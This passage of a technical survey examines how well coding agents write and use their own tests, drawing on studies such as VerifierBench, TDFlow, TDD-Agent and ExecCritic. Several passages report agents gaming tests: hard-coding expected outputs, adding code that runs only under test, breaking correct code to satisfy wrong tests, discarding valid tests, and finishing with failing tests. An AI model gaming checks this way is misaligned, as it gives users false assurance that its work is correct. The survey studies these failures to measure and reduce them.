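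Across six models, 88% of the generated tests were valid. Claude Opus 5's suites killed the most mutants, 55.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra's at 50.1%. The other four models' suites killed fewer than 40%, including those from GPT-5.6 Sol, even though 94.4% of its tests were valid. In one application, the specification let a `run` command accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored all but the first. Claude Opus 5's test used two paths and killed the mutant, while GPT-5.6 Sol's test was correct but used only one path and missed the fault.

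The agents had understood the specifications fairly well. When the same models wrote programs from these specifications, the programs passed 82% of the reference tests on average. Letting the agents run the correct program while writing tests allowed them to look up the right answer for any situation they chose to test, but it didn't raise their mutation scores. This suggests that they chose too few situations. An ordinary request would be harder to understand, because Egashira and colleagues had derived their specifications from the reference tests and then revised them to remove ambiguities.

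Agents look better when compared with human developers. Pasternak and colleagues removed the developers' tests from 240 open-source projects and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones with access to the finished code. On average, each agent's suites killed more mutants than the developers' did. Much of this lead came from writing more tests. Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many as the developers, and each covered 2.2 lines of code on average, against 8.5 for a developer's test. The lead was smaller on larger projects, and on those with 5,000 to 10,000 lines Codex only matched the developers. The mutants were also easier to kill than those in TestSuiteBench, because a program generated them by flipping comparisons or changing numbers.

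An agent can calculate a mutation score while it works by mutating its own code. Egashira and colleagues saw some agents write mutants without being told to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports mutation scores for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using 1,962 mutants of agent-patched code. The agents' tests killed 68.1% of the mutants, and the tests already in the same files killed 45.6%. Only 5.2% were killed by the agents' tests and by none of the other tests in the comparison. A mutation score shows how well tests detect changes to the code's present behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right. Pasternak and colleagues found a faulty oracle in the final test suite in 11.1% of 675 Codex runs. Some of these oracles protected behaviour that the agent had itself recognised as an error.

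### Judging tests and programs by agreement

Without a reference solution, an agent can still see which programs and tests agree with each other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, turned this into a method for choosing a program. Like TiCoder, it runs many generated programs on many generated tests, but it then picks a program without asking the user:

1. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
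2. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass.
3. The method returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Their illustration is a function that returns the square of a number. Suppose the model writes three programs and five tests, two of which are wrong:

| Program | f(3) = 9 | f(0) = 0 | f(2) = 4 | f(3) = 6 | f(1) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
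| `n * n` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `n ** 2` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `n + n` | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The doubling program passes the most tests, but it is alone in its group and scores 1 × 4 = 4. The two squaring programs score 2 × 3 = 6 and win. CodeT relies on the assumption that wrong programs are usually wrong in different ways and so rarely end up in the same group. If the model had also written `2 * n`, the doubling group would have scored 2 × 4 = 8, and the method would have returned a wrong program.

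On one problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, incorrect programs outscored correct ones. The problem asks for a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if it is even. Three programs added the first and last values, as intended, and passed 158 tests, for a score of 474 (3 × 158). Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, but won with a score of 552 (4 × 138).

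CodeT helped on balance, raising the share of problems for which code-davinci-002's first-choice program was correct from 47.0% to 65.8%. With a weaker model, 53 problems had a correct program among the candidates but not in the top group. Chen and colleagues attributed about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous wording, untested corner cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem. Both models are obsolete, but the method is still in use. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses it, using agreement with candidate programs to discard invalid tests. Whether it is used to select programs or tests, agreement measures how consistent a model is with itself, so a mistake that the model makes in both counts in favour of the wrong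 answer.

Mündler and colleagues tried a simpler filter on real repositories. They kept a repair by SWE-agent only if it passed every test SWE-agent had written for the same issue. The share of kept repairs that were correct more than doubled, to 47.8%, but the filter rejected about 80% of the correct repairs.

### VerifierBench

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that acceptance tests written by current agents also err mainly by rejecting good work. In their benchmark, an agent receives a task's instruction and environment, but instead of doing the task, it writes a verifier, a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any proposed solution. The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks. In 95 of them, the verifier judges whether a solution calls the right functions with the right arguments. In 80, it judges a solution's interactions with a simulated environment, such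 as a bank or a shop, or the state they leave behind, which is close to what a planning agent's goal condition does. In the other 47, it judges patches from SWE-bench Verified.

Yin and colleagues then run each verifier on hidden cases, 4,993 in all. Of these, 1,566 are valid solutions: one reference solution per task, plus variants that use different formatting, a different implementation or a different route. The 3,427 invalid ones consist of 2,629 ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and 798 attacks, which exploit gaps in a check or fake a sign of success. The score is

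(% of valid solutions accepted) + (% of invalid solutions rejected) − 100,

with both percentages averaged over tasks. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. A crash or a missing answer counts as an error in either column, so scores can fall below zero.

The researchers ran 19 models in one common harness, called Pi. The table shows eight of them, including the best and the worst.

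| Model | Valid accepted (%) | Invalid rejected (%) | Score | Function calls | State | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 | 83.0 | 29.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 34.6 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 | 72.8 | 16.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 | 85.2 | 16.1 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 79.2 | 44.8 | 71.0 | 0.6 | 66.8 |
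| Qwen3.7 Plus | 57.6 | 82.6 | 40.2 | 57.5 | 30.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7 | 82.5 | 14.2 | 54.8 | −10.6 | −25.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 | 0.8 | −5.6 |

All 19 models rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. The average model accepted 79.2% of the valid solutions to function-call tasks, 40.2% of the valid patches, and 27.7% of the valid solutions to state tasks. The harness raised some scores and lowered others. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 12.2 points in Claude Code and reached 66.2, the best result, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 26.6 points in Codex.

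Among nine models with detailed records, verifiers that rejected every case produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of the wrong rejections. Such verifiers also reject every attack, so resistance to attacks is by itself weak evidence of a verifier's quality. On state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers let no attack through, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

The agents could test their verifiers on solutions they made up, so Yin and colleagues looked into why this hadn't exposed the problem. They read the code and working records of 16 faulty verifiers by GPT-6 Astra. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that its mistaken rule already allowed, which Yin and colleagues call confirmatory self-testing. One verifier, for a bug in the web framework Django, rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The task contained no such restriction, and all four valid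 patches changed a file with that name. The agent's own example of a good patch changed `query.py` instead. That patch passed and the agent's example of a bad patch failed, so the verifier seemed to work. More examples like these would have given the same results whether or not the rule about file names was justified.

In the other eight cases, the agent stopped before any example of a good solution had passed. For a banking task, it wrote a list of permitted operations and left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. Its example of a good solution didn't include that query, and the test run failed anyway because the agent had used up its 20 permitted executions. The finished verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. Setting the model to reason for longer changed the overall score by only +0.5 points in Pi and −1.3 in Claude Code, but in Pi the agent then ran out of executions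 on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks, up from 4.

The researchers chose these 16 verifiers because they had failed, so the even split doesn't show how common either pattern is. They advise tracing every condition in a verifier back to the instructions and trying a solution that differs from the expected one in some permitted way, but they haven't tested whether this helps. An agent checking only its own work is in a somewhat better position than the agents in the benchmark because it has a real solution to run. It will notice a test that rejects everything, though it must then work out whether the test or the code is at fault. A rule that wrongly excludes other solutions does the most damage when the verifier judges someone else's work or selects among many candidates.

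Checks written by people also needed screening. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks and removed 45 because the original benchmark's checks or answers were faulty. They removed all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. As part of the screening, they applied mutation to the verifier itself, removing or loosening one condition at a time and requiring at least one test case to change its result. Agents could do the same with their own checks. If deleting a condition doesn't change the result on any of the agent's examples, those examples never tested that condition.

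### Agents' tests in real projects

Two studies of public repositories show what tests agents add in ordinary work, outside benchmarks that ask for them. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests (proposed changes) that maintainers of 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 showed signs of work by a coding agent.

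Across all projects combined, pull requests with agents changed tests about as often as those without (60.1% and 59.4%). But agents were more active in projects that test less. For pull requests of the same size in a typical project, an estimated 55.0% of those with agents changed tests, compared with 45.8% of those without. Pull requests with agents had about 1.5 times the odds of adding a test, but roughly a quarter lower odds of modifying an existing test and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting one.

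The tests that agents added were structured much like human ones and averaged about 2.4 assertions, not counting tests that had none. In pull requests with agents, 6.4% of tests had no oracle of their own, compared with 10.6% in the "human" group. A test without an oracle fails only if the code crashes. The real rates may be lower, because the count ignored assertions inside helper functions. The sample contains only merged work, which reviewers may have improved, and some developers in the "human" group may have used agents that left no trace. The comparison also doesn't show whether the assertions are correct.

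The other study is about mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database or a payment service. A test of the monthly export might use a mock database that always returns the same two orders, which makes the test fast and repeatable. But if the real database renames the `status` field, the mock still returns the old name, and the test passes while the real export fails. A mutation score won't reflect this problem either if researchers mutate only the export code.

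Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. Agents made 11,035 commits that added or changed test files, and 36% of these introduced new mocks, compared with 26% of the 158,326 other test commits. Part of that gap reflects which projects use agents. In the 282 repositories with light agent use, the median shares were 27% for agents and 24% for everyone else, a negligible difference by the study's measure of effect size. In the 179 with heavy use, they were 36% and 28%, a small effect. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the code, and a manual check of 100 commits confirmed 94. They didn't examine whether each mock was justified, so the study doesn't establish whether agents mock too much.

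## Do agents that write their own tests solve more tasks?

Newer experiments on stronger models suggest that accurate tests help agents solve a few percentage points more tasks, inaccurate tests do harm, and telling an agent to write tests changes little by itself. Researchers have to measure the effect on finished tasks directly, because a sound test makes no difference if the agent would have written the same code without it, and a wrong test can lead an agent to break working code. Three of the main studies seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things. In one, a model that almost never writes test files solves more tasks than several models that nearly always do. In another, an agent solves 94.3% of its tasks with human-written tests and 68.0% with its own. In the third, self-written tests raise the success rate by up to 17 percentage points, provided the agent can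 revise them.

### What models do when testing is optional

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 3,000 were public records of six models that each attempted all 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Its prompt recommends testing edge cases, but the model decides whether, when and how to do so. The table's last two columns count statements in the test files for solved tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote too few test files for a comparison.

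| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Tasks with a new test file (%) | Assertions per task | Prints per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 62.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4 | 97.6 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0 | 98.6 | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0 | 88.4 | 3.6 | 15.9 |

The three models that solved the fewest tasks wrote test files most often, but the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that writing tests hurt them. Comparing each model's solved and unsolved tasks also reveals little. Kimi wrote test files for 97.5% of the tasks it solved and 97.8% of those it didn't. Across all six models, agents ran their new tests more often on unsolved tasks (6.5 times per task, compared with 4.8 on solved ones), but that may be because harder tasks take more attempts.

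*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same benchmark and found that task difficulty can distort such comparisons. Every agent took more steps on the tasks it failed than on those it solved, but among agents attempting the same task, the successful ones took 10% more steps on average. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, such as running tests or scripts that reproduce the bug, also tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.50). The sample is only 19 agents, though, and the correlation may just mean that better models also check their work more. One agent solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation.

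The two studies define testing differently. Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files with names such as `test_export.py`. Running the project's existing tests, typing a quick check into the command line or writing a script named `reproduce.py` did not count. GPT-5.2 wrote tests for 2.4% of its repairs by this measure, but it may have checked others in these ways.

Many of the files that did count as tests didn't set a condition for the code to meet. Across the five models that wrote enough of these files, Chen and colleagues found 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions, or about five to one. A line like `print(result)` can't pass or fail, so the model has to judge whether the printed value looks right. The files also came fairly late, with the first appearing on average 41% of the way through the run on solved tasks and 37% on unsolved ones. This doesn't look much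 like test-driven development, but agents also spend their early steps reading the project, so the timing doesn't establish whether the repair or the test came first.

### Telling a model to write more tests, or fewer

For the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They told two models to write at least one new test file per task, and two others to write no new test files or scripts.

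| Model | Instruction | Tasks on which the model switched as told (%) | Change in tasks solved, out of 500 | 95% confidence interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2 | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8 | −5 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0 | −13 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6 | −9 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

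None of the changes is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that test files don't matter. Both models that stopped writing them solved somewhat fewer tasks, and Kimi's interval extends to a loss of 32 tasks. Chen and colleagues say that the results don't establish equal effectiveness.

GPT-5.2's net change was zero because, with the new prompt, it solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so much of this could be ordinary variation between runs. The models that stopped writing test files could also still run existing tests or short commands, so the experiment removed only one way of testing.

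In a smaller experiment, *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to fit on consumer hardware, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 31% of the tasks with or without TDD instructions to write tests first, but with the instructions its patches broke 9.94% of the regression tests, up from 6.08%. When the agent also received a map showing which existing tests belonged to which source files, its patches broke only 1.82%, but it solved 29% of the tasks. Alonso and colleagues conclude that small models benefit more from knowing which tests to run than from being told what procedure to follow.

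The evidence that the instructions did harm is weak. Four patches that broke all their regression tests account for 683 of the 799 failures under the TDD prompt. The share of patches that broke at least one test rose only slightly, from 30.2% to 33.3%, and the study includes no significance tests. The large models that Chen and colleagues used may also handle a long prompt better.

### TDFlow: tests the agent can't change

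In the experiments so far, the agent could ignore a failing test and finish anyway. TDFlow, the system that Han and colleagues built, makes the tests control the run. It divides the work among several sub-agents, each a language model with a narrow job and few tools:

1. A person supplies tests for the issue, or a sub-agent writes them and runs them to confirm that they fail.
2. Another sub-agent reads the project, the failing tests and their error messages, and proposes a patch. It can't edit files or run commands itself.
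3. The harness applies the patch and runs the new tests along with the regression tests. If the patch is malformed, a sub-agent repairs it without changing the code it inserts.
4. For each test that fails, a sub-agent steps through the program with a debugger and writes a report on the cause.
5. The reports and all the failed patches go back to step 2, where the sub-agent starts again from the original code.

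TDFlow's repair loop ends when every test passes or after ten rounds. If no patch passes every test, the harness submits the one that passes the most new tests without breaking a regression test. Patches can't modify the test folders. Of the systems in this section, TDFlow comes closest to treating its tests the way a planning agent treats φ, because the harness evaluates the tests and nobody can change them once the repair begins.

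Han and colleagues tested TDFlow on SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 to make the repairs. It solved 94.3% of the tasks with human-written tests and 68.0% with tests written by Claude Sonnet 4 (the paper's introduction gives 69.8%). On tasks where every generated test was a true fail-to-pass test, it solved 93.3%. They conclude that agents can already satisfy good tests about as well as people can, and that writing good tests is the remaining obstacle.

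TDFlow's 94.3% is less impressive than it looks because the human-written tests it received were the benchmark's grading tests. Those tests also contain information that the issue may leave out and that self-written tests couldn't supply, such as the name `get_annotation` in the faulty task described earlier. Han and colleagues also couldn't run 45 of the 500 tasks. They must have left at least some of these out of the calculation, since solving all of the other 455 would give only 91%. Counting all 45 as failures would give about 86%.

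TDFlow didn't see the grading tests in the experiment that produced the 93.3%, so access to them can't explain the result. But the figure covers only tasks for which a model wrote valid tests, and these are probably the clearer and easier ones. We can't tell how much the tests contributed without knowing how many of the same tasks the agent would have solved with no tests.

TDFlow's 68.0% also looks low compared with ordinary agents. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, the general-purpose agent OpenHands solved 71.8% with GPT-5 and no such loop. The comparison is rough because the settings differ, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that TDFlow trails other systems when it writes its own tests. They attribute this to the rule against changing those tests. If a generated test is wrong, TDFlow works towards the wrong goal in every later round.

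They also looked for test hacking, their term for passing the tests without solving the problem, for example by hard-coding the expected output or adding code that runs only during a test. Three programmers inspected the patches and logs from the runs with human-written tests, 300 from the smaller benchmark SWE-bench Lite and 500 from SWE-bench Verified. A run counted as hacking if at least two of them flagged it. Seven of the 800 runs met that standard, four on Lite and three on Verified, and all seven were scored as failures. The system's prompts warn against hacking and its tools can't edit tests, so this rate of about 1% is a poor guide to agents without those restrictions.

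### TDD-Agent: tests the agent can revise

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, took the opposite approach to TDFlow. Their agent first reads the project and writes a set of tests, U₀, then writes the code, C₀. After that it repeats two steps:

E_t = Execute(C_t, U_t)

(C_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = A(C_t, U_t, E_t, R)

Here E_t is the test report from round t, R is the repository and A is the agent. After a failure, the harness prompts the agent to work out whether the code or the tests are at fault, and the agent can change either or both. After a pass, the harness prompts it to consider whether the tests are thorough enough. The agent can finish whenever it is confident, and the harness stops it after ten rounds. In TDD-Agent, the agent can therefore update the goal condition, whereas in TDFlow U_{t+1} always equals U_t.

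Yu and colleagues used RepoEval, a benchmark in which the agent writes the missing body of a function in an existing Python project. It has 455 such tasks from eight projects, and the projects' own tests serve as held-out tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by mini-SWE-agent, the full TDD-Agent and four reduced versions of TDD-Agent.

| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
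|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 61.3 | 84.2 | 53.0 |
| No tests, code written once | 68.4 | 73.6 | 53.0 |
| No tests, repeated reflection on the code | 72.1 | 81.5 | 54.1 |
| Tests first, then code written once | 69.9 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| Tests first, tests frozen, code revised | 70.1 | 79.6 | 57.4 |
| Tests first, tests and code revised | 78.2 | 90.8 | 59.3 |

Writing tests before the code added only 1.5 to 2.9 points when the agent then wrote the code once and stopped. On 224 short programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, asking models to write test cases as part of their reasoning, without running them, added 0.6 to 1.7 points. Thinking through examples seems to help a little, but most of the benefit comes after the agent has written a first version of the code.

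Frozen tests did worse than reflection for two of the three models. In reflection, the agent rereads and revises its code without running anything. In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent that reflected without tests dropped from 60% to 52% on 50 hard Rust problems, because it couldn't tell whether its code was already correct and kept making harmful edits. But all three of the newer models improved by reflecting, so reflection is now a stronger baseline for judging self-written tests.

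Letting the agent revise its tests added 2.0 to 11.2 points over freezing them. Some of this gain comes from correcting wrong expectations in the tests. The rest may come from new tests, since the full version is the only one in which the agent is invited to extend its tests after its code passes. Yu and colleagues ran each round's tests on the correct solution and found that the tests' validity, coverage and mutation score generally rose from round to round.

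The advantage over mini-SWE-agent is harder to interpret. With GPT-5-mini, the full version leads by 17 points, but the version without tests also leads by 7, so part of the gain must come from differences in tools and prompts. Yu and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, and a model that reasons for longer might gain less from writing down its assumptions as tests.

An agent that can rewrite its tests could cheat by making them accept faulty code. Yu and colleagues checked the failed tasks for cases where the agent had broken correct code to satisfy a wrong test, or discarded a valid test to keep faulty code. These made up 3.0% of GPT-5-mini's failures, 4.8% of DeepSeek's and 8.1% of Qwen's. In most failures, the final code passed all of the agent's own tests but failed the project's. Some of the agent's tests expected the wrong result, and others were correct but too weak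 to expose the fault. Qwen also sometimes finished while its own tests were still failing, which the harness allowed.

### Why the results differ

| | Chen and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Repair a reported issue | Repair a reported issue | Write one missing function |
| Main comparison | The same model with different instructions | Human-written and generated tests | The same agent without tests, or with frozen ones |
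| What counted as a test | A new file with a test-like name, even if it only prints | A test that the harness runs and nobody can change | A test file that the agent submits and can revise |
| Effect of a failing test | None, unless the model reacts | The harness starts another round | The harness asks for a revision, but the agent may stop |
| Models | Six large models from late 2025 | GPT-5, with tests by Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-30B |

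The studies' different baselines explain much of the conflict. In TDD-Agent, a version of DeepSeek v3.2 scored 17 points higher with revisable tests than with no tests. In Chen and colleagues' study, a version of the same model lost only 1.8 points when told to stop writing test files. TDD-Agent's baseline couldn't run any code, while the model in mini-SWE-agent, which Chen and colleagues used, could still run the program, the existing tests and any short command. Being able to run code probably helps much more than saving the checks in a test file. TDD-Agent's 6.6-point lead over mini-SWE-agent on RepoEval with DeepSeek is a fairer estimate of what TDD-Agent's loop adds for an agent that can already run code.

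Results also depend on the task. On RepoEval, the agent knows the name and arguments of the function it must write, so it can write a test that calls the function directly. On SWE-bench Verified, it first has to find the fault, and the issue may not specify the externally visible behaviour of the repaired code, so valid tests are harder to write and frozen tests are riskier.

### The same agent with better and worse tests

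*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) holds the agent fixed and varies only the quality of the tests, which none of the other three studies does. It also uses newer models. A test agent writes a test from the issue without seeing any patch. The harness accepts the test if it fails cleanly on the original code, and then freezes it. A repair agent writes a patch, sees the result of the frozen test, and can revise the patch up to five times. A pass ends the run automatically, but the agent may also submit a failing patch if it judges the test to be wrong. If the test agent can't produce an acceptable test, the first patch is final.

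In one Django task, for example, the first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument wasn't empty, so it accepted an empty list. The frozen test failed because it required an error in that case, and the agent then corrected the condition.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the results when the repair agent received feedback from the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests.

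| Repair agent and benchmark | No test feedback | Tests by the same model | Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | 85.7 | (same) | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Bench Pro | 61.6 | 62.3 | (same) | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

Compared with having no tests, Qwen solved fewer tasks with its own tests and more with GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a true fail-to-pass test for 87.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen for 22.2%. Further training raised Qwen's rate to 62.2%, and with tests from the trained model, the original repair agent solved 64.1% of tasks. For this agent, self-written tests went from harmful to helpful somewhere between fail-to-pass rates of 22.2% and 62.2%.

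These results also help explain TDFlow's 93.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 81.5% of the tasks without test feedback and wrote a true fail-to-pass test for 87.8%. At least 69% of all tasks must therefore belong to both groups, so the agent could already solve at least about four-fifths of the tasks for which it wrote a valid test. TDFlow used older models, but the same overlap probably explains much of its high success rate on such tasks.

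Feedback from the grading tests raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SWE-bench Verified by only 8.2 points, much less than TDFlow's gap of 26 points suggests. Feedback from its own tests raised the score by about half as much. On SWE-Bench Pro, the grading tests added 11.8 points and its own tests added only 0.7. Tao and colleagues suspect that coverage is the reason. Each generated test targets a single behaviour, but a typical Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one for a typical Verified task. The run ends when the frozen test passes, even if that test covers only a third of the task. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, which may also contribute, since a correct self-written test doesn't help an agent pass a faulty grading test.

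Tests can help more when an agent builds something from scratch. In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents create 20 web applications from short descriptions. Their tool, TDDev, writes acceptance tests from the description and shows them to the user for review. After the agent writes the code, a testing agent clicks through each test in a browser and reports what went wrong. With capable models, this raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 points. A weaker model benefited only when a stronger one did the testing, which agrees with Qwen's results in ExecCritic.

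The web gains are not directly comparable with those on SWE-bench. A SWE-bench project comes with thousands of lines of working code and usually plenty of tests, whereas a new web application has neither. The browser also gives the agent information it can't get by reading its own source files, such as a login form with no submit button.

### The cost of self-testing

The extra tests use computing time that the agent could use for other work. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write test files, it read 9.0% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and wrote 19.8% more, but solved the same number of tasks. When they told Kimi to stop writing test files, it read 49.0% fewer tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks. DeepSeek read 32.9% fewer and solved nine fewer. Whether halving Kimi's reading justifies solving 4% fewer tasks depends on how much each solved task matters.

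Wrong tests are especially expensive when nobody can change them. TDFlow cost $1.01 per issue with human-written tests and $4.12 with generated ones. Of the $4.12, $1.29 went on writing the tests and $2.83 on trying to satisfy them, nearly three times what it cost to satisfy the human-written tests. Han and colleagues think the likely reason is generated tests that don't reproduce the issue. TDFlow can't give up early, so it uses all ten rounds on a test that no correct program can pass.

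TDD-Agent's overhead is smaller and varies by model. With GPT-5-mini, it read about 156,000 tokens per task, compared with 116,000 for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek, the difference was 3%. On a local copy of Qwen, a task took 48 seconds instead of 27. Most of the improvement came in the first six or seven rounds, so a lower limit on rounds would reduce the overhead.

An agent could also spend the same effort on fresh attempts. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using extra computation with Qwen3-Coder-30B on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The steps in the table are interactions between the agent and its tools, totaled over all tasks.

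| Method | Tasks solved | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 (37.8%) | 41,332 |
| Repeated self-verification | 184 (36.8%) | 189,371 |
| Blind retries | 213 (42.6%) | 139,632 |
| Independent retries | 221 (44.2%) | 130,564 |
| Eight samples | 234 (46.8%) | 275,943 |
| Differential verification | 264 (52.8%) | 132,697 |

When the agent repeatedly checked its own work, it took more than four times as many steps as in a single attempt and solved five fewer tasks. Retrying the task worked better than repeated checking and took fewer steps. Between 78% and 85% of the checks led to no change in the code.

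Differential verification, the most successful method, also relies on tests the agent writes, but it runs each test with and without the patch. A test that passes both times doesn't count. This is the fail-first rule of TDD, which an agent can apply even after writing the code. The method also directs the agent to different parts of the program and different kinds of repair, so running the tests both ways explains only part of the gain.

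A test that passes this check can still accept a wrong patch. Mohsin and colleagues had the model write tests for a fixed collection of correct and incorrect patches. Only 26.8% of the patches that passed its tests were correct. Training the model with a reward for tests that fail on incorrect patches raised the figure to 41.7%.

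## What happens when the same model writes the code and the test?

When an agent runs its own test, neither a pass nor a failure shows whether the code is right, because the test may be wrong. In the customer table example, if the user wants Ann's two rows merged, the correct output has four rows. An agent that misreads the instruction would keep five.

| | Test expects four rows (right) | Test expects five rows (wrong) |
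|---|---|---|
| Code returns four rows (right) | Pass. The agent stops with finished work. | Fail. The agent may correct the test or break the code. |
| Code returns five rows (wrong) | Fail. The agent may repair the code or spoil the test. | Pass. The agent stops with Ann still in the table twice. |

When wrong code passes an equally wrong test, no failure prompts the agent to look again, and its run ends exactly like a successful one. In most of the tasks that Yu and colleagues' TDD-Agent failed, the agent ended up passing its own tests, though some of those tests were too weak rather than wrong.

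A wrong test can still catch wrong code. If the code returned all six rows unchanged, it would fail the test, which mistakenly expects five. The dangerous case is when the code and the test are wrong in the same way, because the test then passes.

### How shared mistakes change the odds

The chance that both are wrong is

P(code wrong) × P(test wrong, given that the code is wrong).

Suppose the code is wrong on 20% of tasks and the test is also wrong on 20%. If the mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tasks. If the test is wrong in 60% of the cases where the code is wrong, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. These rates are invented for illustration, and the table applies them to 100 tasks.

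| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the test wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Only the code wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

The test is wrong on 20 tasks in both columns, so a researcher who measured only the accuracy of the tests would see no difference between them. If wrong code always passed a wrong test, the agent would see passes rise from 68 to 84, and the share of passes where the code is wrong would rise from 6% to 14%. If wrong code passed a wrong test only half the time, those shares would be 3% and 8%.

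There are good reasons to expect the same mistakes in the code and the test. The model can misread an ambiguous sentence the same way both times, and some inputs are hard for everyone. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program still had correlated failures.

It is harder to say how often mistakes in the code and the test match. CodeT assumes that they rarely do, and *BACE* (2026), a paper on improving code and tests together, defends this assumption on the grounds that there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) suggests a limit to this. Disagreement among programs sampled from one model revealed only about two-thirds of the cases in which the model made errors. The comparison did not include tests, but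 a test written by the same model could easily share the errors it missed.

### How much a pass is worth with current agents

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, compared agents' own test results with held-out tests. Ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each built 73 software features in a total of 263 stages. At every stage the agent received a new specification and extended its own earlier code, and nobody told it whether the previous stage had worked. Converted to shares of all 2,630 stages, the results were roughly these:

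| Agent's last test run | Held-out tests for the new behaviour pass | They fail |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 39% | 35% |
| Failed | 6% | 8% |

The work was correct only slightly more often when the agent's own tests passed (52.7% of the time) than when they failed (45.2%). The other 12% of stages had no clear test result.

Many of the false passes occur because the agent builds on unnoticed faults from earlier stages. After a successful stage, 28.7% of passing runs were false passes, compared with 75.5% after a failed stage. The overall figures therefore overstate the problem for an agent doing a single task on sound code. Weak tests also account for some of the false passes.

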